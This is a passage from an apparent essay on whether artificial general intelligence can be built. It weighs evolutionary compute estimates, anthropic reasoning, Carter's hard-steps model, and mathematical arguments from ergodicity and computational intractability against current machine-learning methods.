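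- About 10<sup>19</sup> insects are alive at any time. With 10<sup>5</sup> neurons each, as in a fruit fly, they have 10<sup>24</sup> neurons.
- Allowing ten times as many for all animals together gives 10<sup>25</sup>. Humans hardly affect the total, since before farming they had fewer than 10<sup>18</sup> neurons between them.
- Nervous systems are less than a billion years old. Running a billion years in one means simulating 10<sup>9</sup> times faster than life, which is as much work as simulating 10<sup>34</sup> neurons at normal speed.
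- One neuron at normal speed costs about 1,000 operations per second in a very simple model and 1.2 million in an electrically realistic one. Models that lump neurons together might need only 1, and the most detailed might need 10<sup>10</sup>.

Multiplying the last two lines gives between 10<sup>34</sup> and 10<sup>44</sup> floating-point operations per second (FLOPS). Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup>, so their low end is a thousandth of what their inputs imply. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOPS. Ordinary computers were becoming ten times more powerful every 6.7 years, and at that rate even the published low end was a century away.

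To compare this with the models of 2026, we have to convert rates into totals, because developers report a training run's total operations. A year has about 3 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds. The research institute Epoch AI lists the training run for xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a *New York Times* figure of nearly 10<sup>27</sup> for OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra.

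| Estimate | FLOPS for a one-year run | Total operations | Multiple of GPT-6 Astra's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end as printed | 10<sup>31</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> | 300 billion |
| Low end from the inputs | 10<sup>34</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> | 300 trillion |
| High end | 10<sup>44</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>51</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

Epoch AI also reports that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, training runs would reach the three totals in roughly 16, 21 and 35 years. The growth almost certainly can't continue that long, because much of it has come from spending more. The largest known AI data centre already represents about $35 billion in capital costs.

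Engineers could use far less computation than evolution did by avoiding its waste. Natural selection doesn't specifically favor intelligence, and often works against it, because a bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature. Much of selection acts on other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, and mutations that have always been lethal keep recurring. Shulman and Bostrom could not say how much computation an engineer would save, but suggested that it might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Taking 10 orders off the corrected low end leaves a computation 30,000 times the size of GPT-6 Astra's training. Taking off 25 leaves one that a home computer could finish in a day. This range is too wide to show whether computers will be powerful enough soon.

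The figures also leave out the computing power needed to simulate the animals' environment. A sceptic might insist on a physically realistic environment, which would need far more computing power than the brains. Evolving robots in the real world would avoid this but could take millions of years. Shulman and Bostrom think a simpler environment that directly rewards abstract reasoning would probably work better than an imitation of nature.

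The totals in the table apply only to building AGI by re-running evolution. They are not a minimum for other methods, since nobody trained GPT-6 Astra that way. They could be far too low even for evolution if intelligence rarely evolves. If it arises on only one planet in a trillion, an engineer who copied evolution's method should expect to need about a trillion planets' worth of computing.

### Every civilisation finds that it evolved

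Both arguments share a premise that depends on whether the Earth was lucky. Shulman and Bostrom compare two hypotheses. Under *Non-hard Intelligence*, small improvements lead all the way from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life produce human-level intelligence. Under *Hard Intelligence*, workable designs are so rare that only 1 in 10<sup>1000</sup> planets with life produce it.

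These hypotheses are very different, yet under both of them every civilisation that looks into its own past finds that evolution produced it, because where evolution failed, nobody exists to observe the failure. This is the same observation selection effect that made it certain that the first example of intelligence would be biological, and the likelihood ratio again seems to be 1. If so, our having evolved is no evidence that evolving intelligence is not hard.

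*Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) describes an objection to this reasoning by Whitmire, who was writing about the origin of life. Brandon Carter had argued that life on Earth has a probability of 1 whether life starts easily or hardly ever, because we could only find ourselves on a planet where it did start. Whitmire replies that evidence can be informative even if we already have it, and that we should ask how probable life on Earth was before it began. That probability is higher if life starts easily.

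Whitmire is right that known facts can support theories. Astronomers knew about the odd motion of Mercury's orbit for decades before Albert Einstein explained it, and it still counted in favour of his theory. But astronomers could have observed a different orbit, whereas nobody on Earth could have found it lifeless. The remaining dispute is whether a theory should get credit for making observers more likely to exist.

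### God's Coin Toss

Philosophers have two well-known answers, which Shulman and Bostrom illustrate with a puzzle. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know all this and find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. You were certain to be in one of the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had a 10 in 1,000, or 1%, chance if it landed tails. The likelihood ratio is 100 to 1, so the probability of heads rises to 100/101, or about 99%.

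Under the *self-indication assumption*, your existence is also a reason to favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Tails creates a hundred times as many people as heads, so before you see your room number you should think tails a hundred times as likely. Your low number then favours heads by 100 to 1, which cancels the first effect and makes the probability of heads one half.

| | Probability of heads before you see your number | Probability after you see it is 10 or lower |
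|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling only | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| With self-indication | 1/101 | 1/2 |

If we use self-sampling alone and take evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, every member of the class finds that it evolved, however rare such beings are, so our own evolution doesn't favor either Hard or Non-hard Intelligence. If we add self-indication, our evolution becomes nearly conclusive evidence for Non-hard Intelligence. Non-hard Intelligence implies about 10<sup>1000</sup> times as many planets with observers like us, so its odds against Hard Intelligence rise by the same factor. Shulman and Bostrom point out that even if other evidence made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times more probable than Non-hard Intelligence, someone who accepts self-indication should still happily bet ten billion dollars against a cent that Hard Intelligence is false.

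Many people find this objectionable, because it settles a question about biology with almost no biological evidence, and no fossil or experiment could realistically change the answer. The assumption also has the strange result that anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that we live in one. It can turn a slight suspicion that we live in a computer simulation into near certainty, because simulated people could vastly outnumber the rest. Defenders of self-indication can accept all this, and for them the shared premise of the evolutionary argument is well supported. But people who reject such conclusions in cosmology can't fairly rely on the same assumption when it favours AGI.

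Self-indication favours intelligence that evolves fairly reliably but takes billions of years, rather than the easiest possible evolution. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, and we see no sign of aliens. If intelligence arose early on most planets, few observers would find themselves on a planet as old as ours, and aliens might have settled the Earth before humans could evolve.

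### Octopuses, crows and elephants

People who use self-sampling alone have to look at the biological record, and the selection effect doesn't apply to much of it. The effect can hide how hard a step was only if our ancestors, or the ancestors of any observer, had to take it. Shulman and Bostrom give echolocation as an example of a step they didn't have to take. Suppose you think two hypotheses are equally likely, that echolocation exists on 1% of planets with observers like us and that it exists on 100% of them. We could be here without bats, so finding echolocation on Earth makes the second hypothesis a hundred times as probable as the first.

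Intelligence in animals only distantly related to humans is similar evidence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, good memories, visual communication and tool use. The line leading to crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty, with no training in the task, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools, have some sense of number and pass the mirror test for self-recognition.

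This is evidence that complex learning, memory and tool use are not flukes of human ancestry. It may also mean such abilities need less hardware than people once assumed. Moravec wrote in *Robots That Rove* that animals with near-human behaviour have nervous systems of a hundred billion neurons, but the ravens that did about as well as apes in tests have tiny brains.

Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives a 40% probability to human-level intelligence having been extremely hard to evolve. They put 10% on an obstacle at or before the first nervous systems, 10% on one between the first nervous systems and a crow's abilities, and 20% on one between a crow's abilities and a human's. If evidence from convergent evolution completely rules out the second possibility, the other two make up 30 of the remaining 90 percentage points, and the probability of extreme difficulty falls to 33%. The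 evidence is relevant, but most of the original 40% came from the other two possibilities.

The early obstacle is hard to rule out because nervous systems seem to have evolved only once. Octopuses, crows and people all inherited them, so if neurons took extraordinary luck, all three lines benefited from the same luck. The common ancestor could also have passed on something less visible, as happened with eyes, which evolved in many separate lines but all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins that the ancestor already had. Separate lines can also depend on the same change in their surroundings. Crows and elephants both evolved after an asteroid wiped out most of the dinosaurs, and perhaps neither would exist otherwise.

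These animals provide almost no evidence about the later obstacle, because no octopus or crow line has reached human level. The last stretch may be very hard, or the first species to finish it may take over the planet and leave no room for another. In the latter case, observers would nearly always find themselves alone, even if many species could have reached human level. Shulman suggests in a set of slides that our worm-like ancestor's brain may have had a design that happened to be easy to extend, and that we would not be here if it hadn't. Crows' brains may also work in a way that can't be scaled up, just as nobody could turn a chess program into an AGI by making it bigger, even though chess programs beat every human at chess.

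### Carter's hard steps

The timing of evolution offers separate evidence, from which Carter concluded in 1983 that intelligent life is rare. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) sets out his reasoning and then criticises it.

Carter noticed that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected life of ten billion years. We have no theory that predicts how long intelligence usually takes to evolve on a planet like ours. If it usually takes far less time than the Sun lasts, we should have found ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it takes about as long, Carter thought the match would be a coincidence, because biological evolution and the burning of stars have nothing to do with each other. He chose the third possibility, that it usually takes far longer. In that case, most stars die before intelligence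 evolves on their planets, and where it does evolve in time, it probably evolves fairly late, as it did here.

Carter may have put too much weight on coincidence. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025), which makes the same assumption about unrelated timescales, tests it on radioactive nuclei. Of about 3,000 kinds, only 38 have a half-life between 0.1 and 10 years, so a half-life picked from the list will rarely be even roughly one year. But half-lives range from tiny fractions of a second to far longer than the age of the universe. The test supports Carter only if the time needed to evolve intelligence could have fallen almost anywhere in a similarly enormous range.

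Carter supposed that evolution had to get through a few *hard steps*, each of which would on average take longer than the time available. The chance of completing *n* of them by time *t* is then proportional to *t*<sup>*n*</sup>. So among planets that succeed within a habitable period *T*, the share that had already succeeded by time *t* is

(*t*/*T*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Later estimates shortened the Earth's habitable period, because the warming Sun will probably make the planet uninhabitable in a little over a billion years. If 1.1 billion years remain out of 5.5 billion, then *t*/*T* is 0.8. With one hard step, 80% of successful planets would have finished at least as early as the Earth. The share falls to 21% with seven steps, about 1% with twenty, and about 1 in 5 billion with a hundred. So under this model, evolution could have depended on a handful of hard steps but not on hundreds.

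We can learn little about how hard each evolutionary step was from when it happened. Shulman and Bostrom quote an example from the economist Robin Hanson that shows why. Somebody has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average to open. You hear only about people who succeed. In one successful run, the times were 0.005, 0.087, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. You can pick out the two easy locks, but the other three took about the same time, because anyone who spent longer on them ran out of time and went unreported. In successful runs, a lock that takes a million years on average would also be opened in about that time.

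The chance that evolution produces human-level intelligence can still be tiny. If evolution on a planet had to get through three hard steps, each taking on average a million times as long as the planet lasts, about one such planet in 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> would complete all three, and its fossil record could look like ours.

Shulman and Bostrom take some encouragement from the timing of human evolution. Hard steps tend to be far apart, so the model makes it very unlikely that more than one occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. If there were seven hard steps and the appearance of humans was the last, the chance that any of the other six also fell in that period is about 0.8%. But one hard step in that period would be enough to make human intelligence rare. The model also leaves out another kind of luck. Suppose nervous systems arise quickly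 on most planets, but nearly always in a form that can never support human-level thought, and the first form to arise crowds out the rest. Human-level intelligence would then be extremely rare, but its timing would look normal on the planets where it evolved.

### A history without hard steps

In a 2025 article in *Science Advances*, Mills and colleagues reject Carter's assumption that the timing of biological evolution was unrelated to the planet's timetable. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, humans need at least 53–59% of the oxygen in today's atmosphere. The air has reliably held that much for only about 400 million years, the last 9% of the Earth's history. An open fire needs more, about 88% of today's level. People could not have evolved on a young Earth, so Carter's first option is open again. Intelligence may be likely to evolve once conditions allow, and may have evolved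 late because those conditions took so long to develop.

Mills and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the five events that people most often propose as hard steps: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened only once, which is a large part of why people think they were improbable. One other explanation is that an event may have happened several times but left only one surviving line. An amoeba called *Paulinella* turned captured bacteria into its own photosynthetic organs 90–140 million years ago, much as the ancestors of plants had done over 900 million years earlier. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had died out long ago, biologists would believe that photosynthetic organs had evolved this way only once.

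A first success can also prevent a second. Early life may have eaten its later rivals, and oxygen from photosynthesis destroyed the conditions in which life first formed. Humans may have removed their closest competitors, though researchers still debate whether they drove the Neanderthals to extinction. Mills and colleagues add that most of the abilities behind human technology, such as tool use and passing on learned behaviour, have precursors in other animals.

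They do not claim that they have refuted the hard-steps model or that *Homo sapiens* was inevitable. If their alternative is right, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough, and telescopes may be able to detect them. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) already describes the criticism as having blunted the impact of Hanson's "grabby aliens" model, which relies on hard steps.

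In his reply, *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson grants that each event might have been delayed until conditions were right. But the events are spread fairly evenly through the Earth's history, and the gaps between them are about as long as the time the planet has left. Hard steps would produce that pattern, and Hanson thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence without them. He also asks why the universe looks empty. If evolution often gets as far as humans, something else must nearly always stop civilisations from spreading where we could see them, and he complains that Mills and colleagues don't explore what it might be.

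The argument from spacing is good, but it relies on only five events, which people chose partly because they seemed important. The lack of any sign of alien civilisations is weaker evidence about intelligence, because civilisations could be common without spreading through space.

Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) argue in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* that the great obstacles were the genetic code and symbolic language, neither of which is on the usual list of five. A code is useless without machinery to read it, and in living cells the code itself specifies that machinery, so the two had to develop together. Using a model from game theory, they conjecture that only a narrow range of evolutionary paths leads through such a bottleneck. If they are right about language, the human line recently got through a very hard step. Engineers can avoid repeating that step because they can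 train a machine on existing human languages.

### From evolution to engineering

How hard human-level intelligence was to evolve is a different question from how hard it is to engineer. Natural selection changes designs a little at a time, and each version has to survive and reproduce. Engineers can throw a design away and start again, or take a part from an unrelated machine. They also have a finished example to examine, so they don't have to repeat evolution's search, even if human-level intelligence evolves on only one planet in 10<sup>1000</sup>. Emulating a brain would be the most direct way to use that example.

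A task can be non-hard for evolution and still defeat engineers, because it counts as non-hard even if evolution needed a planet full of animals and most of a billion years to solve it. Engineers can draw a more limited conclusion from the evidence. If several animal lines evolved flexible learning and problem-solving, workable designs for those abilities are probably not extremely rare, which should help anyone searching for one by any method.

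How much this should change someone's mind depends on how closely they think the two kinds of difficulty are connected. Suppose a person starts with even odds on whether designs for general intelligence are common or rare, and thinks the evidence from octopuses and crows is twice as probable if such designs are common. That evidence raises their probability that the designs are common from 50% to 67%. If they give engineers an 80% chance of building AGI when designs are common, and a 60% chance when designs are rare, since engineers can still study the brain, their confidence that AGI is buildable rises only from 70% to about 73%. Someone who thought engineers had almost no chance if designs were rare would change their mind more.

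Evolution's success is even weaker evidence that current methods will reach AGI. Evolution and AI training both search for something that works, but they start from different materials and reward different things. Natural selection altered genes over many generations of animals that had to find food and avoid being eaten, while developers adjust an artificial network to do well on text and tasks.

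## Technical arguments that AGI cannot be built

Many people who doubt that AGI is possible argue from the mathematics of prediction, from the theory of computation, or from weaknesses they see in today's neural networks. Each of their arguments depends on a particular premise. To answer the argument, a defender of AGI has to show that the premise is false or at least doubtful, not just call the doubters anthropocentric.

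### A world that keeps changing

The AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025) that AGI is mathematically impossible. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith 2026) defends the claim against critics. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human beings are *complex systems*, whose parts interact in ways that depend on context and never settle into a fixed pattern. Mathematicians can model such systems only partially. Computers can only run mathematical models, so if nobody can adequately model human intelligence, no computer will ever have it, however fast it is.

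Landgrebe and Smith's argument doesn't imply that humans are special. They call their position a version of strict materialism. They count all organisms and all of inanimate nature as complex systems, so their argument would apply to a crow's intelligence as much as to a person's.

The formal part of the argument is about *ergodicity*. A process is ergodic if the average over one very long run equals the average across all possible runs. For a quantity *X* that changes over time, this means

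lim<sub>*T*→∞</sub> (1/*T*) ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*T*</sup> *X*(*t*) d*t* = E[*X*]

The left side is the average over a single run as its length *T* grows, and E[*X*] is the average across runs. Rolling a fair die is ergodic. One person who rolls it a million times gets an average close to 3.5, and so do a million people who roll it once each. In a non-ergodic process the two averages can differ, and what happens in a run may depend on how it started and what has happened since.

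Landgrebe and Smith take an example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, so expected wealth grows by 5% a round, but most players lose money over many rounds. A player who wins once and loses once has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original money, a factor of √0.9, or about 0.949, per round. Suppose many people start with $100 and play 100 rounds. Their average wealth should be about $13,150, but a typical player, with 50 wins and 50 losses, ends up with 52 cents. Only about 14% of players come out ahead, and the average is high because a few players win enormous sums.

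From here the argument runs as follows:

1. Developers train a model by adjusting it until its average error on a set of examples is small.
2. A small error on those examples guarantees a small error later only if the later cases come from the same distribution, meaning that the same kinds of case turn up equally often.
3. Human beings and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so the later cases always come from a different distribution.
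4. No sample of past behaviour is therefore adequate, and nobody can get an adequate model of human intelligence from one.

Steps 1 and 2 are standard. Step 3 is less secure, because a process can be non-ergodic and still easy to predict. Suppose someone picks at random between a two-headed and a two-tailed coin, then tosses the chosen coin forever. Every run is all heads or all tails, while the average across runs is half heads, so the process is non-ergodic. Yet anyone who has seen one toss can predict all the others. Peters's gamble is also easy to model. A short program can simulate it, and an observer who watches one player for a few dozen rounds can work out both factors and roughly how often each occurs.

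Landgrebe and Smith reply that the gamble is too simple to generalise from, and that real complex systems lack its regularity. They may be right, but then their argument depends on the separate claim that no stable rules underlie the changes in human life, and non-ergodicity doesn't establish that claim.

Governments pass new laws and teenagers invent slang, so a model trained on last year's data will meet cases it has never seen. The largest gap in the argument is the step from having no guarantee that a model will handle such cases to concluding that no model can be adequate. Most people who learned to drive in Madrid can drive safely in Oslo, though they have no mathematical guarantee of it.

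### Universal approximation and computable physics

Some critics of Landgrebe and Smith appeal to a theorem about neural networks. In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved that a simple network with enough units can imitate any continuous function as closely as anyone likes. If *f* is the function, *K* a closed and bounded range of inputs, and *ε* any margin of error above zero, then some network *g* satisfies

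|*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)| < *ε* for every *x* in *K*

The critics reason that intelligent behaviour is a function from situations to responses, so some network can produce it.

Landgrebe and Smith answer that the theorem shows only that a suitable network exists, not that training will find it. This is correct, so the theorem does not prove that current methods will reach AGI. They also object that the theorem covers fixed functions on a bounded range of inputs, while complex systems have no stable function to imitate. This objection is weaker, because a fixed network can respond to new circumstances if its input includes information about them. For example, a currency converter that takes today's exchange rate as an input gives different answers on different days, though its rule never changes. Whether a network responds well depends on what it has learned.

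Other critics rely on the bold form of the physical Church–Turing thesis, which implies that a computer can simulate a brain. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the thesis is a conjecture. They accept that simulating a brain might be possible in principle, but deny that anyone could ever obtain the equations and starting state needed to do it. Their denial is most convincing if a simulation has to track every particle, but Chalmers's emulation argument doesn't require that.

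They add that even an exact simulation of one brain would not predict what happens in an open environment. This is true but doesn't matter much, because people can't predict their environment either, and a simulation as capable as the person it copied would be an AGI.

### Whether a model has to be perfect

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the same university as Smith, replies to the first edition of the book. He distinguishes an *epistemic* "cannot", which means that nobody currently knows how to do something, from a *logical* "cannot", which means that no method could exist. Turing established a logical "cannot" when he proved that no program can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

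Landgrebe and Smith say that the impossibility they claim is mathematical in this sense, but Rapaport finds no such proof in their book. Landgrebe and Smith repeatedly write that "known" or "existing" mathematics cannot model complex systems, which leaves room for new mathematics. They answer that the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg had ruled out the revolution this would require. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority and observes that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus, though their descendants invented it.

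Rapaport's more important objection is that AGI may not need a perfect model. According to the book, "inexact predictions are insufficient" for a machine that replaces people in complex tasks. But people make inexact predictions all the time, and a self-driving car only has to have no more serious accidents than human drivers do to match them. Landgrebe and Smith themselves count steam engines and computers as complex systems, and engineers build both without a complete mathematical analysis. Rapaport also cites the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith's point that every model has to leave things out, because anyone who attended to everything would be unable to act.

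Brains make this objection stronger. A brain acts in the same changing world as a machine, and it also learned from a limited sample of the past. Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain can respond suitably to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and that this ability is what they mean by intelligence. Yet nobody gave the brain an adequate mathematical model of its surroundings, so if it can respond suitably without one, such a model is not required.

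The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) argues that brains can cope with a changing world because deeper regularities remain even when the details change. Natural selection did not prepare humans for the Moon, but astronauts could function there because it has enough in common with the Earth for past experience to be a useful guide. In a universe where the future had no simple relation to the past, people would do badly too. They sometimes do badly in this one, as Burke and Wills did in the Australian interior.

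Landgrebe and Smith can reply that a brain is not a computer. It copes with change because of its physical makeup, whereas a computer has only its model. This reply is consistent, but the argument then depends on a new premise, that brains handle change by some physical means that no obtainable program can match even approximately. The mathematics of ergodicity does not support this premise. A trained network also differs from a model that a scientist writes down, because its developers don't have to understand the rules it learns. Researchers can test how well such a network handles unfamiliar cases.

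Landgrebe and Smith expect machines to fail such tests when given sequences of words or symbols absent from their training material. Taken literally, the prediction has already failed, since almost any long message to a chatbot is a sequence that nobody has written before. A more charitable reading is that machines will fail at problems that are new in substance. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students with new problems every year. Mathematics has fixed rules, so this doesn't show that the same models could manage a hospital ward, but the problems were hard and the models had not seen them.

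### A proof that learning is intractable

Unlike Landgrebe and Smith's book, *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) offers a theorem. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues accept that thinking is a form of computation, but argue that engineers cannot create human-like intelligence by machine learning because the task is *intractable*, meaning that the work grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic amount of computing is enough. For a tractable problem, the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size *n*, such as *n*<sup>2</sup>. When *n* is 100, *n*<sup>2</sup> is 10,000, while 2<sup>*n*</sup>, which grows faster than any fixed power, is more than a million trillion trillion.

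They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The data are pairs, each with a situation *s* and something a person might do in it. They come from a distribution *D*, which describes how people behave. The engineer faces this problem, which van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning:

- *Given:* a number *K* and a way of taking samples from *D*.
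- *Task:* find a program no longer than *K* that, with probability at least *δ*(*n*), yields an algorithm *A* for which

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*<sub>*s*</sub>] ≥ |*B*<sub>*s*</sub>| / |*B*| + *ε*(*n*)

Here *n* is the length of a situation's description, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*<sub>*s*</sub> contains those a person might show in situation *s*. The fraction on the right is therefore the chance of getting a human-like behaviour by guessing. *δ*(*n*) and *ε*(*n*) may be small but must not shrink faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*.

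This requirement is very weak. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours, 10 of them are human-like in each situation, and describing a situation takes 100 bits. Guessing succeeds 1% of the time. If *ε*(*n*) is 1/*n*, the engineer needs an algorithm that succeeds 2% of the time, and the learning method only has to find such an algorithm occasionally.

The proof uses a second problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives samples of *n*-bit strings, each labeled 0 or 1, and is promised that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to say which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling the two cases apart is intractable despite the large gap between them, given standard assumptions about computation.

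Suppose a fast method for AI-by-Learning existed. Anyone could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance by treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours. They would run the method several times, test each resulting program on fresh samples and keep the best. That program should clearly beat a coin toss if a perfect program exists, but can't if no short program does, so the test would quickly show which case is true. Since Hirahara showed that nobody can solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no fast method for AI-by-Learning exists. They infer that AI systems built in the near future will be "at best decoys", impressive in casual use but unlike people under careful testing.

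### Human data and arbitrary data

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this proof. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce *D* as the distribution of human behaviour, but their proof lets *D* be any distribution that a computer can sample quickly. A method that learns well from human behaviour might fail on the strange distributions in Perfect-vs-Chance, and then nobody could use it to solve that problem. The proof therefore rules out only a method that learns from every distribution that can be sampled quickly, and computer scientists already knew that some easily computed functions are unlearnable.

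Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto shows the flaw in the proof by replacing "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would imply that no machine can learn to classify those photographs, which machines have done since 2012. A similar substitution would "prove" that no machine can learn the trivial task of telling whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

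Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players almost always make legal moves, and writers mostly produce grammatical sentences. A learning method can have an *inductive bias*, a built-in preference for certain kinds of pattern, that suits this structure. The networks that first succeeded on ImageNet had a bias that suited natural images. Van Rooij has stressed that the proof allows only distributions that a computer can sample quickly. Guerzhoy answers that these still include data unlike anything people produce, such as the output of a cryptographic function designed to be unpredictable.

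Protein folding shows the same difference. The general problem of predicting how a chain of amino acids folds is intractable. *A Critique of Yudkowsky's Protein Folding Heuristic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that evolution kept only a small and regular selection of the possible chains, and that AlphaFold learned to predict those: "The problem is not hard, it's just big." The essayist Gwern objects more broadly that complexity arguments against AI use theorems that hold only under conditions people forget when they apply them.

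Guerzhoy also considers a possible repair to the proof. People with pen and paper can carry out complicated algorithms, so human behaviour may include some of the unlearnable functions. But these functions become easier to learn if the data include people's working. If the working is left out, a failure to learn them may be uninteresting, because people could fail in the same way. For example, a learning algorithm can't learn to predict messages in a code whose secret key is missing from the data, but neither can a person.

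Another difficulty for van Rooij and colleagues is that language models seem to meet their low standard. A language model chooses its next word, or piece of a word, from tens of thousands of options, and on ordinary text it picks the one a person wrote far more often than it would by guessing. They maintain that AI systems still fail the standard because errors multiply as situations become more complex. That is possible, but only testing the systems could show it, since the theorem does not cover human data in particular.

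The two sides still disagree. Guerzhoy's reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the proof. Guerzhoy claims to have shown only that nobody has proved human behaviour unlearnable, not that it is learnable. That same year, in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest repeated the claim that approximating human cognition by machine learning is intractable.

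### What brains show against a worst-case result

Van Rooij and colleagues grant that a fast algorithm for human behaviour exists, because people's brains run one, but argue that an engineer could not find it. The brain's ability to think therefore doesn't refute their theorem. In the same way, someone who knows the number for a ten-digit combination lock can open it in seconds, but finding the number may take billions of tries.

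Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, asks instead how brains came to exist. The Earth is a physical system, and it produced creatures that use language. If no physical process can produce such creatures tractably, either an exponentially unlikely event happened here, or the standard assumptions about which problems are intractable are wrong. Computer scientists have not proved those assumptions, and Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt them than to believe in the unlikely event. The observation selection effect weakens this reasoning, as it weakens other arguments from evolution's success. Evolution also didn't work by learning from samples of human behaviour, so its success can't refute a theorem about learning from such samples.

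Children are a better counterexample. A child learns to speak and act like other people in a few years, largely by observing them. So at least one learning method works on human data, and the theorem can't be true of every method if *D* means human behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that a child starts with a brain that evolution has already prepared, and that finding an equally good starting point is the hard part for an engineer. The human genome holds only about 750 megabytes of information, but nobody could find the right 750 megabytes by trying combinations at random. Children therefore show that human behaviour is learnable with the right inductive bias, but not that engineers have that bias or will find it.

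### Objections to current methods

Other arguments apply only to current methods of building AI. Guerzhoy sorted the best-known doubts about language models by the kind of limit involved. Some people hold that no computer could use language at a human level, or that doing so would take a computer too long. Others hold that these networks cannot represent the necessary processes, or that using language isn't computation at all. Guerzhoy found that surprisingly many arguments amount to a different claim, that a network could represent the ability but cannot learn it from any feasible amount of data.

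Such claims can quickly turn out to be wrong. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller reported that the language model GPT-2 could not complete "Three plus five equals", and argued that no model that learns from text alone could. GPT-3, released the same year, could do simple addition. One failed prediction doesn't discredit every objection, but it is a reason to check each one against what later systems did.

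**Compounding errors.** In talks in 2023, Yann LeCun argued that models which write one word at a time are bound to go wrong in long answers. If each word has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and the model can never get back, the probability that an answer of *n* words is correct is

(1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With an error rate of one word in a thousand, a 1,000-word answer has a 37% chance of being correct, and a 5,000-word answer has less than a 1% chance.

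The arithmetic is right, but it applies only if errors are never corrected. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps and a model makes a mistake in 1% of them. Without corrections, it will finish correctly about once in 23,000 attempts. If it notices and repairs 99% of its mistakes, it will succeed about 90% of the time. By 2025, developers had trained models to write out long chains of reasoning in which they could abandon a bad approach and try another. The Olympiad solutions came from models of this kind. GPT-6 Astra's work on the Minecraft fly is a more recent example, since a program like that fails if its pieces don't fit together.

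The objection still has some force where nobody checks the AI's work. Landgrebe and Smith complain of high error rates in AI-written code and cite outages at Amazon in March 2026, though they also call language models "very effective and efficient if their output is carefully reviewed". A programmer can test whether code works, but there is no such test for advice on how to raise a child.

**Data-hungry learning.** The linguist Noam Chomsky, with Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull, wrote in the *New York Times* in March 2023 that a child acquires language "speedily from minuscule data", while ChatGPT is a "lumbering statistical engine". A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the early teens. Meta trained its 2024 Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly 100,000 times as much.

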